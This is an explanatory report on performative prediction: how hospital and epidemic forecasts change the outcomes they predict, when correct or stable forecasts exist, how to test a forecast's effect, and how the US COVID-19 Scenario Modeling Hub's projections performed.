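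Zou and colleagues warn that widely used methods may already be doing harm. That seems unlikely in Hong Kong, where only about 3% of patients respond and the simulation suggests a small benefit, if any effect. The simulation simplifies patients' behaviour by assuming that those who use the figures always choose the hospital with the shortest total of travel time and posted wait. It also assumes that patients are treated in order of arrival, while real departments treat urgent cases first, which makes any one patient's wait harder to predict.

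Park and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a simulation. When they raised the share of patients sensitive to posted waits to 15% and based the posted figure on the past hour instead of the past three, average waits fell by 4.6% and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor fell by 8.5%. Posting a predicted wait, or the median instead of the 95th percentile, brought further gains. No hospital has yet tested whether these gains occur in practice.

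### Why comparing high and low forecasts proves nothing

A hospital may also want to know whether a forecast for an individual patient changes that patient's outcome. Comparing patients who received high forecasts with patients who received low ones is not enough to find out, because an accurate model gives high forecasts to people who are already more likely to have the outcome. Suppose 20% of the patients a model labels "high risk" return to hospital within a month, compared with 5% of those it labels "low risk". If the model is accurate, that gap would appear even if nobody looked at its output.

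It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real effect. If 10% of high-risk patients and 5% of the other group would normally return, and the forecast prompts follow-up care that halves the high-risk rate, both groups end up at 5%. The comparison then shows no difference, even though the follow-up care prevented half of the returns in the high-risk group.

Comparing only patients with similar characteristics does not help much either, because the model calculates its forecast from those characteristics. Patients with identical records get the same forecast, so researchers cannot compare patients who differ only in their forecast.

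Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. A virtual coin toss gives each case a prediction of "yes" or "no", regardless of the person's characteristics. Decision-makers respond to the prediction, and the researchers record what happens. Because chance alone determines who gets which prediction, the two groups should otherwise differ only by random variation. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have affected those outcomes.

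The test compares the two outcome rates with a chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether a difference in proportions could be due to chance. A difference counts as real if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when predictions have no effect.

### How many cases the test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of cases in each group, where *a* and *b* are the outcome rates after the two predictions:

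N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The chi-squared statistic must reach 3.841 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome after one prediction and 8% after the other. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.18 − 0.18² = 0.3276, and the bottom is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. Dividing gives 409.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 1,570 patients per group.

The usual formula for a clinical trial gives about 3,200 patients per group, compared with 1,570 from Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula. Their formula calculates how many patients would make the result just significant if the observed rates were exactly 10% and 8%. In a real sample, the observed difference will vary around two percentage points. About half the time it will be smaller, and with 1,570 patients per group it will not be significant. The test would therefore miss a real effect about half the time,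 although the paper presents the formula as giving the minimum number needed for reliable detection.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect, and trials usually aim for at least 80%. The true difference must be 1.96 times its standard error (the typical size of its random variation) for 50% power, and about 2.80 times for 80% power. Since the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, raising power from 50% to 80% requires a sample (2.80 / 1.96)², or about 2.04, times as large. The same factor applies to other small differences.

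| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 210 | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 1,570 | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 6,600 | 13,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample required, so a hospital with a few thousand patients has no realistic chance of detecting a small effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of outcome rates that are too close to tell apart with the cases available. A non-significant result in such a region doesn't show that the forecast has no effect.

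A test can also miss an effect if a high-risk label helps some patients and harms others, because the benefits and harms may cancel out in the overall rates. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can therefore confirm that predictions have an effect but can't rule one out.

Their evidence for the method comes mainly from simulated effects added to existing datasets. They found no dataset collected to study the problem, so their one real example uses a Japanese fashion website that had positioned items at random. They treated an item's position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position appeared to affect clicks in the men's data, but the effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. The example shows that the statistics work, but a position on a web page isn't a prediction, and the result has little bearing on how doctors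 respond to a risk score.

### Alternatives to random predictions in patient care

Hospitals can't ethically give clinicians random predictions. Of 100 patients at high risk, about 50 would be labelled "low risk", and some would lose care they needed. The hospital would also be knowingly giving clinicians meaningless information to act on. If it told them so, they would ignore the predictions, and the test would find no effect even if they would have followed a real model. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that where effects are subtle and random predictions are unethical, it may be wrong to use a model at all unless some non-interventional method can detect its effects. However, hospitals can also test the effect of a genuine forecast by withholding it from some people.

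In the simplest version, the model produces a forecast for every patient, and a random draw decides whether clinicians see it. Patients whose forecast stays hidden receive the care they would have had without the model. Researchers can then compare patients with equally high forecasts, some shown and some hidden, so the comparison isn't distorted by high-risk patients being different to begin with. Hiding forecasts is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether they help. A hold-out set also withholds forecasts, but its purpose is to provide data unaffected by them for updating the model.

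The sample can still be large. If the model flags one patient in five, and showing the flag cuts the outcome rate among flagged patients from 10% to 8%, the trial needs about 3,200 flagged patients in each group, or about 16,000 patients per group including those not flagged. Clinicians may also apply what they learn from the visible forecasts to patients in the other group, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

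Researchers can similarly vary what patients see. In a field experiment at a city emergency department, Debo, Ibanez and colleagues (2022) gave patients personalised machine learning estimates of their wait to see whether this improved satisfaction. The same approach could test whether the estimates affect patients' decisions to leave or stay.

Randomizing individual patients works less well for a public website, because a hospital can't hide it from half the population. Instead, hospitals can introduce the forecast at different times, in random order, so that researchers can compare hospitals that have it with those that don't yet. The two hospitals in London, Ontario, started publishing on the same day, so Xie and Youash had no comparison hospital and couldn't separate the effect of publication from other changes between winter and summer.

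Staggered introduction works better with many hospitals, because patients at the same hospital share its staff and its local outbreaks. A sample of 3,000 patients from two hospitals provides much less information than 3,000 from thirty. Neighbouring hospitals can also affect each other. If one hospital in Hamilton had published its waits and another had not, patients put off by a long wait at the first might have gone to the second, and a comparison between the two would have counted each of them twice, as a loss at the first and a gain at the second. To avoid this, all the hospitals in a city would have to start publishing together, which leaves fewer units to randomise.

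Natural experiments can measure the effect of forecasts or alerts without anyone withholding them on purpose. Many hospital models have a cut-off like the rounding points at Niagara Health. For the Mayo Clinic's crowding alerts, it was a probability of 0.8. Hours with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81 should be almost equally likely to become crowded, but staff received alerts only for those at 0.81. Comparing what happened next would give an estimate of the alert's effect. The estimate would apply only to hours near the cut-off, though, and there may be too few of them to detect anything but a large effect.

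## Working out whether a correct forecast exists

A forecaster can try to allow for a forecast's effect on its own outcome. If a forecast of 120 occupied beds would lead planners to free some of them, the forecaster could publish a lower figure. But planners would respond less to the lower figure, so it would need correcting too, and so would the next one. These corrections may or may not arrive at a forecast that comes true, depending on the response function, which gives the outcome for each forecast the planners might receive.

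### Morgenstern's argument and the replies of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. He thought this problem applied to predictions about society in general, but not to predictions about nature.

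A forecast can influence an outcome and still match it, so the last step of the argument doesn't follow. For example, patients might need 120 beds if no forecast were made. If a forecast of 110 leads planners to free ten of those beds, patients will need 110, as forecast.

Two papers from 1954 give general conditions under which a forecast can be correct even though it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a published forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. They distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. All three showed that some forecast will equal the outcome it causes if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast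 never makes the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the reasoning with a pencil and a square. The bottom of the square shows the forecast, from 0 to 200 beds, and the side shows the number of beds patients then need, on the same scale. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the forecast equals the outcome. The response function is a line drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the need can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the need can't be above 200. The line must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. For a forecast of several numbers, such as the need on each ward, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

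The sketch also shows how many correct forecasts there can be. If higher forecasts always lead to lower outcomes, the line slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. A self-fulfilling forecast may have many correct values. Suppose 100 patients need a bed every day, and a hospital staffs exactly as many beds as it forecasts and sends any other patients elsewhere. It will fill 80 beds if it forecasts 80, and 90 if it forecasts 90. Every figure up to 100 is correct, although the lower ones leave more patients without a bed.

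The 1954 replies refute the claim that a public forecast must be wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* points out that they don't show how to find a correct one. They also don't apply when a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump.

### Three ways a hospital might respond

Suppose patients at the hospital with 100 staffed beds will need 120 beds every week unless planners act. After each week, the model retrains on that week's outcome alone, so its next forecast is the number of beds patients needed that week.

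**All or nothing.** Planners postpone 25 operations whenever the forecast is above 110, and none otherwise. A forecast of 110 or less leads to a need of 120, and a higher forecast leads to a need of 95. No single number is correct. On the sketch, the pencil has to leave the paper at 110 and come down on the other side of the diagonal. Retraining alternates between 120 and 95, as in the report's first example. The forecast with the smallest error is 110, which is ten beds too low. (A conditional forecast avoids the problem by giving one figure for each action.)

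Suppose planners free half a bed for every patient forecast above 100, so the need is 120 − 0.5 × (forecast − 100). Setting the need equal to the forecast gives 1.5 × forecast = 170, so the correct forecast is about 113.3. Retraining also leads to this forecast. Starting from 120, the forecasts run 110, 115, 112.5 and 113.75, and eventually settle at about 113.3.

If planners overreact and free 1.2 beds for every patient forecast above 100, the same algebra gives a correct forecast of 109.1, but retraining doesn't reach it. At a forecast of 120, planners free 24 beds, so the need is 96. At a forecast of 96, they free none, so the need is 120, and the cycle repeats. Retraining fails even from a forecast of 110, which is less than one bed too high. The next forecasts are 108, 110.4, 107.5 and 111, and each misses the correct figure by 1.2 times as much as the one before. The thirteenth retraining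 takes the forecast below 100, and from then on it alternates between 120 and 96.

Even if each decision-maker follows an all-or-nothing rule, their combined response can be gradual. Suppose 25 surgeons each postpone one operation when the forecast reaches their trigger point, and the trigger points are spread evenly between 100 and 150 patients. Over that range, the hospital frees one bed for every two extra patients in the forecast, which is close to the half-bed response. If the trigger points all lie between 100 and 120, it frees 1.25 beds per extra patient, and retraining makes the forecast cycle. A regional forecast that many hospitals use is therefore more likely to have a nearly correct value than a forecast for one planner with one cut-off.

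### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the modern field and has the same main title as the later survey. The 2020 paper extended the question from single numbers to whole models, which make different predictions for different patients. Its framework has four parts.

- The **distribution map** is their name for D(θ), the data that follow from using a model with settings θ. In the hospital example, θ is simply the forecast and D(θ) is the need.
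- The **performative risk** of a model is its average error on the data its own use produces: PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ), where ℓ is the loss, a formula for the size of an error.
- **Repeated risk minimisation** is their name for retraining. Each new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data its predecessor produced.
- A model is **performatively stable** if it has the lowest loss on the data from D(θ) for its own θ, so that retraining returns the same model. It is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

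Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, which is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's settings. The shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one set of data into the other. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given shift in the data can move the best model. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

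When the forecast is a single number graded by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition reduces to a sensitivity below 1. This means that changing the forecast by one bed must change the number of beds needed by less than one.

| Response | Sensitivity | Correct forecast | Retraining from 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a bed per patient | 0.5 | 113.3 | Settles at 113.3 |
| 1.2 beds per patient | 1.2 | 109.1 | Alternates between 96 and 120 |
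| All or nothing above 110 | Unlimited | None | Alternates between 95 and 120 |

The all-or-nothing response has no finite sensitivity because the number of beds needed differs by 25 between forecasts of 110 and 110.01. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

The proof shows that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from every starting point. With the half-bed response, the forecast starts 6.7 beds too high, and the error halves each time, to 3.3, 1.7, 0.8 and 0.4 beds.

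Retraining can still converge when the sensitivity is above the limit. The theorem uses the steepest part of the response function, and a steep stretch far from the correct forecast may not prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining *can* fail at any sensitivity at or above the limit. It can also fail when the response is very weak, if the loss isn't strongly convex.

Their framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But after several weeks of forecasts that miss by 24 beds, planners would probably stop believing them, and the response function would change.

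### Stable and optimal models

With the half-bed and 1.2-bed responses, the correct forecast has no error, so it is both stable and optimal. The stable forecast and the optimal one differ when outcomes remain uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same formula can describe patients.

Suppose that a group of patients would have a 60% chance of dying if doctors received a neutral forecast of 50%. Each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% increases the chance of death by a quarter of a point, because doctors treat less aggressively. The stable forecast is 63.3%, because 63.3% of the patients then die. But a forecast of 70% has a lower average squared error, 0.230 against 0.232, even though only 65% die. Overstating the risk by five points adds some error, but raising the death rate from 63.3% to 65% removes more, because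 outcomes are slightly easier to predict at 65%.

The optimal forecast is therefore not a correct forecast, and more patients die because of it. A forecaster can reduce error by making outcomes more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering", as opposed to learning.

A hospital can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. No such check exists for optimality, because data collected under one model don't show what would have happened under another. This matters less when the sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved, because Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity. But convergence alone is poor evidence that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the sensitivity is between half the limit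 for convergence and the limit itself, so retraining converges, but to the model with the *highest* performative risk of all.

### Finding a stable model when the response is strong

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on data from several past models, rather than just the latest, speeds up convergence and makes it possible in a wider range of problems. For example, with the 1.2-bed response, if each forecast is the average of the last two weeks' needs, the sequence is 120, 96, 108, 115.2, 106.1, 107.2, 112, 108.5, and it settles at 109.1.

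Another approach is to measure how the outcome responds to the forecast and calculate the correct forecast from that. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome is the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the prediction. The half-bed response has this form above 100, since the need is 170 minus half the forecast. Two rounds of retraining, which take the forecast from 120 to 110 and then to 115, are then enough to calculate both parts. The second change is −0.5 times the first, which gives the strength of the response. The fixed part is 110 + 0.5 × 120 = 170, and the correct forecast is 170 / 1.5 = 113.3.

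This calculation works even when retraining would never settle. With the 1.2-bed response, forecasts of 112, 105.6 and 113.3 give the correct answer of 109.1. But starting from 120 gives 108 instead, because the second forecast is 96 and planners don't respond to forecasts below 100. Random variation is a bigger obstacle. If demand varies by five beds a week for unrelated reasons, a change from 110 to 115 may be only noise. Hardt also shows that the calculation can fail if the response changes over time.

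Hardt's other remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large predictions. Modellers normally use it to stop a model fitting noise. In this linear setting, a heavy enough penalty makes retraining settle however strong the response is. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty to the squared error equal to half the squared distance between the forecast and 100 beds. With the 1.2-bed response, retraining then settles at a forecast of 107.4. The need at that forecast is 111.1, so the forecast is stable under the penalised loss but too low by 3.7 beds. Hardt gives a formula for converting the stable forecast to the correct one, but using it requires knowing the strength of the response.

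Without that conversion, only the ranking of cases is usable, not the numbers themselves, and even the ranking may change if some cases respond more strongly than others. A reliable ranking might be enough for choosing which patients a nurse should call first, but it is no use for deciding how many beds to staff.

There may be no fast general method for finding a stable model when the model has many settings. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the sensitivity passes the limit, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium and doubt that one exists. The 2026 result holds even for squared error and a linear response.

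Someone forecasting a single number can find the correct forecast by trial and error, if demand is otherwise steady. In the example where the need falls by 1.2 beds for each extra bed forecast, a forecaster can try 110, see that the need is lower, try 105, see that it is higher, and keep trying the midpoint between the closest forecasts on either side. The fifth forecast is 109.4, within a third of a bed of the correct one.

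A forecaster can avoid the hardness result by retraining on all past data each round, keeping every model, and picking one at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that, with a strongly convex loss such as squared error on a single number, this mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, whatever the response function. Stable here means that no single model would do appreciably better on the data the mixture produces.

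When the response is all-or-nothing, no single forecast is stable. Retraining on the full history gives forecasts of 120, 95, 107.5, 111.7, 107.5 and 110 beds, which approach 110. The actual need keeps switching between 120 beds in about 60% of weeks and 95 in the other 40%, which averages 110. The forecast becomes steady, but it is still ten beds too low in most weeks and 15 too high in the rest. Always forecasting exactly 110 would do better, with an error of ten beds every week.

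Trying out models also takes time. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced the number of models that a forecaster has to deploy, so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings in the model. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. They also note that even a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. A hospital that has to validate each version would manage fewer, so the guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest for a model with dozens of settings. If the sensitivity is at or below Perdomo and colleagues' limit, the hospital can at least avoid randomising, because averaging the models' settings gives a stable model.

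### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster might settle for calibration. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo proved that calibration is always possible when forecasts affect outcomes but not the patient characteristics that go into the model. An efficient algorithm can find randomised forecasts that are calibrated overall and within many groups of patients at once, even if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. It needs about as much data as it would if nobody acted on the forecasts. This is a much stronger answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 papers gave, because it includes a method for finding the forecasts.

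Perdomo also gave an example showing that calibration can have little value. The true chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated, because the true chance is 51% half the time and about 49% the other half, which averages to about 50%.

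These forecasts are always about 50%, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average squared error is 0.25, and no fixed forecast in the example has a larger error. A forecast of 0% is slightly miscalibrated, since the event then happens 1% of the time, but its error is only 0.01. A forecast of 100% has the same error, because the event then happens 99% of the time. The two forecasts therefore score equally on squared error even if the event is a death, which is far more likely after a forecast of 100%.

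Guaranteed ranges are harder to provide than calibrated averages. Conformal prediction produces ranges that contain the outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that useful ranges of this kind are possible at a stable model only if the sensitivity is below 1, and that more data is needed as sensitivity approaches 1. The paper measures sensitivity by the largest change in the probability of any event, so its limit differs from Perdomo and colleagues', and a response that passes one test may fail the other.

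### Accurate forecasts with bad outcomes

A wrong forecast can serve patients better than a correct one. With the half-bed response, the correct forecast of 113.3 leaves the hospital about 13 beds short. A forecast of 140 would lead planners to free 20 beds, enough for every patient. But that forecast would be 40 beds too high, and planners who noticed would soon ignore such forecasts.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies this conflict in a game that can represent containing an epidemic. Each person in a group decides whether to cooperate, which means giving something up. If too few cooperate, everyone risks a loss. A forecaster predicts what each person will do, and people who trust the forecast choose whatever is best for themselves. Cooperating is a person's best choice only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator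 short.

Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 cooperators. If the forecast is that a particular 50 people will cooperate, each of them knows that the group will fail without them, so all 50 do, and the forecast comes true. If it predicts 60 cooperators, everyone concludes that the group can manage without them, and nobody cooperates. If it predicts 20, everyone concludes that cooperating is pointless, and again nobody does. The model then retrains on what happened and predicts that nobody will cooperate, which is also correct. (A prediction of 49 produces 51 cooperators in the first round and none after that.)

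Both 50 and zero are correct forecasts, but only one of the 101 possible starting totals leads to lasting cooperation. Góis and colleagues proved that the chance of ending with no cooperation approaches 1 as the group grows; for N people, it falls short of 1 by an amount of order 1/N. Retraining reaches its final state within two steps, after which anyone monitoring accuracy would see no errors.

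The theorem assumes that everyone trusts the forecast completely, belongs to one group and cares only about their own payoff. Many people wear a mask or get vaccinated without calculating whether their choice will be decisive, so the result exaggerates the danger for a real epidemic. In simulations, Góis and colleagues relaxed two of these assumptions. They put 20 people in a network, grouped each person with their direct contacts, and let trust rise and fall with the forecaster's accuracy. Training the forecaster for accuracy still led to very little cooperation unless the required share of cooperators was low, at 20% or 30%. Training it to increase the number of successful groups produced more cooperation and less accurate forecasts. This required knowing how people would respond to each forecast, which no public health agency knows in such detail.

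## Choosing between a single forecast, scenarios and conditional forecasts

In the all-or-nothing example, where planners postpone either 25 operations or none, no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster can give them two figures, 120 beds if all surgery goes ahead and 95 if they postpone the 25 operations, and both stay correct whatever the planners decide. Similarly, public health agencies in an epidemic can publish a forecast for the next few weeks, projections for several possible futures, or a separate forecast for each action the government is considering.

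### Which decision each product serves

| Product | Question | Decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range forecast | What will happen in the next one to four weeks? | Where to send staff, beds and supplies | Too short for decisions about policy |
| Scenario projections | What would happen over the coming months under each set of assumptions? | How much capacity to plan for | None of the scenarios may occur |
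| Conditional forecast | What would happen after each possible action? | Which action to take | People may respond in ways that the list of actions leaves out |

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers short-range flu forecasts that the agency collects weekly from academic, industry and government teams. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* suggests that such forecasts can guide operational planning and help officials decide how much intervention a disease requires. If officials intervene, they may make the forecast wrong, unless it covers a period too short for the intervention to matter.

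A short horizon works when responses to the forecast take longer than the horizon to affect the outcome. Most people who will enter hospital with COVID-19 next week have already caught it, so closing restaurants today would prevent few of those admissions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) cite this approach in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. It comes from a study of Germany and Poland by Bracher and colleagues, who chose horizons short enough that unknown changes in public health measures should have little effect.

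The choice depends on the delay between people's response to a forecast and its effect on the outcome, so a horizon that is short enough for a single forecast of one target may be too long for another. People's responses are more likely to undermine a two-week forecast of infections than a two-week forecast of deaths, because people can start avoiding infection on the day they read it. In hospitals the delay may be close to zero. Geisinger's bed forecast looks only a day or two ahead, but its managers can reschedule surgery within that time.

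A government deciding whether to close schools needs to consider what could happen in the months after the closure. Britain's pandemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O, avoided issuing forecasts for this purpose. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, this was partly because forecasts can be self-defeating and partly because outcomes depended on behaviour, policy and biology, which were outside the committee's remit. It issued scenarios instead, along with projections two to six weeks ahead, but journalists and the public widely took the scenarios for predictions.

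Scenarios can differ in something nobody controls, such as whether a new variant appears, or in something officials decide, such as who should get a vaccine. Projections for a mild and a severe variant help a hospital decide how many beds to keep in reserve, but they don't help a health minister choose between policies. The minister needs scenarios that differ in policy, and the projections for those scenarios together serve as a conditional forecast.

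### When a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist

Boeken and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the forecast to the action, because officials read the forecast before they decide, and another runs from the action to the outcome. If there are no other arrows, the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing the action. For any given action, the probability of the outcome is then the same whatever the forecast was, and the action is said to "d-separate" the forecast from the outcome. An arrow directly from the forecast to the outcome would break this separation.

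A conditional forecast is correct if, once it is released, the probability it gives for each action equals the true chance of the outcome after that action. Boeken and colleagues proved that a forecaster who knows only the diagram can be certain that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the action separates the forecast from the outcome.

One half of the proof assumes separation. The chance of the outcome after each action is then a fixed number that no forecast can change, so the forecaster only has to state it. The other half assumes that the forecast can also affect the outcome other than through the action. The diagram shows that this effect exists but not how people respond to the forecast. They might read it and do whatever makes it false, in which case no forecast is correct.

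The theorem concerns whether a correct forecast is certain to exist, and one may still exist without separation. With the half-bed response, for instance, the single figure of 113.3 is correct. Showing this required the response function, which a causal diagram doesn't contain.

Boeken and colleagues give a simple example about social distancing. Officials impose distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. If the forecast is 80%, officials act and there is no outbreak, so the true chance was 0%. If the forecast is 30%, they do nothing and the outbreak happens, so the true chance was 100%. The same reasoning applies to any other number, so no single forecast can be correct.

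Now suppose the forecaster gives a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials choose the action with the lower chance, so they impose distancing and there is no outbreak. Both forecasts are correct, and they would have been correct even if officials had ignored them.

Conditioning on the action can also stop a retrained model from alternating between forecasts of 120 and 95 beds. If the hospital records whether it postponed surgery, the model learns 120 from the weeks when it didn't and 95 from the weeks when it did. Boeken and colleagues proved that, given separation and enough data, one round of retraining produces a correct conditional forecast, which further retraining leaves unchanged. Their proof requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecast. Planners who postpone surgery in every busy week violate this requirement.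 The hospital then collects no new data for checking the figure of 120, and nobody would notice if it had fallen to 105.

### How the condition fails in practice

Boeken and colleagues accept that separation may be hard to justify for a real forecast. The most obvious difficulty is that the public also reads forecasts. If people see a forecast of a large outbreak without a distancing order, many may stay at home before any order comes. The outbreak is then smaller than forecast, even though officials issued no order, as the forecast assumed.

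An agency could show its forecasts only to officials, but forecasts can leak, as one of SPI-M-O's confidential worst-case scenarios did. Forecasters could also condition on behaviour as well as policy, for example by stating how many admissions to expect if people cut their contacts by 30%. This requires a measure of behaviour, and a French modeller at the workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* noted that the Google mobility data their team had used were no longer available. It also makes the forecast less useful, because officials can't order a 30% fall in contacts and would still need to know which orders, such as closing restaurants, would produce one.

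A crude record of the policy causes a similar problem. An alarming forecast may lead to a stricter order, or to better compliance with the same order. If the only categories recorded are "distancing" and "no distancing", they don't capture these changes, so the outcome under "distancing" still depends on the forecast.

Separation also fails if the policy and the outcome share an unrecorded cause. Suppose half of all waves are severe, and distancing halves admissions in every wave.

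| | Mild wave | Severe wave |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions without distancing | 400 | 800 |
| Admissions with distancing | 200 | 400 |

Officials have laboratory reports that show how severe the wave is, but the modellers don't. After an alarming forecast, officials impose distancing however severe the wave is, and admissions with distancing average 300. After a reassuring forecast, they impose it only if the reports show a severe wave, so admissions with distancing average 400. The correct figure for admissions with distancing therefore depends on whether the forecast was alarming or reassuring.

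The record can also mislead by making distancing appear to do nothing. After reassuring forecasts, admissions are 400 both in severe waves with distancing and in mild waves without it. If the modellers obtain the laboratory reports and give a figure for each combination of policy and severity, the effect of distancing is visible again.

Even when separation holds, only the forecast for the chosen action can be compared with an outcome. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for the actions that might be taken, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for those that won't be. In their example, officials impose distancing, so the forecast that an outbreak is certain without it remains untested. The records would look the same if the virus had been dying out anyway. Ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecaster for misstating the forecast for the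 action not taken.

### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest test of scenario projections in an epidemic comes from a group of American modelling teams that began working together in December 2020. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the group's first 16 rounds of projections, which ran from February 2021 to November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks ahead, nationally and by state.

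The Hub's coordinators asked state and federal health officials which questions mattered most, then refined the scenarios with the modellers. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two uncertainties at two levels each. For example, vaccine uptake might be high or low, and a new variant might spread more or less easily. Early rounds focused on vaccines and measures such as distancing, and later ones on new variants and waning immunity. Each team ran its own model on the same scenarios, and the Hub averaged the teams' probabilities after dropping the highest and lowest values.

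The coordinators usually chose the two levels so that the real value would fall between them. Howerton and colleagues could check this for 19 of the 28 uncertainties in the 14 rounds that the Hub published, and the real value fell between the levels for 14 of the 19. In three rounds, one of the uncertainties was how strictly states would maintain distancing and similar measures, but the evaluators lacked the data to establish which of those scenarios had occurred. A forecast that is conditional on a policy can't be checked unless someone records which policy was followed.

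The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections. In seven of them, reality departed sharply from the scenarios because a variant they had not included became dominant. This happened an average of 22 weeks into the projections, with a median of 16. The Hub took about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published projections, which left less time to use them. Omicron arrived during one such interval, and the Hub withdrew that round before releasing it.

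From the thirteenth round on, the scenarios covered hypothetical variants that could evade immunity, and Howerton and colleagues judged that all of these rounds remained valid. Their judgment is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because the evaluators couldn't check the details of the variant scenarios, and scenarios that cover a broad category of possible variants are hard to contradict.

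### How the projections compared with simple baselines

To grade the Scenario Modeling Hub's projections, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. They compared the Hub's combined projection with a model that assumed no change from current levels, and with forecasts that a sister project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, had made four weeks before each date. They used the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges that are too wide or miss the outcome. A ratio below 1 between the Scenario Modeling Hub's score and a comparator's means the Scenario Modeling Hub did better.

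| Target | Score relative to "no change" | Score relative to four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The projections were clearly better than assuming no change, though not in every round. In the worst round for cases, their error score was more than three times that of the "no change" model. The projections did worse than the four-week forecasts, but for a week six months into a round, the forecasters had seen five more months of data. The evaluation favoured the projections in one respect, because Howerton and colleagues chose the scenarios that best matched what had happened, while the forecasters had only one attempt.

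The Hub's 95% ranges were too narrow, containing about 79% of outcomes, but they still did much better than those of a typical single model, which contained about 40%. For anyone planning hospital capacity, the most serious weakness was in predicting turning points. The middle projection correctly identified whether numbers were rising, falling or flat in 43% of cases, the same as the four-week forecasts, compared with 33% for guessing. But it identified only 24% of the increases, when hospitals most need a warning.

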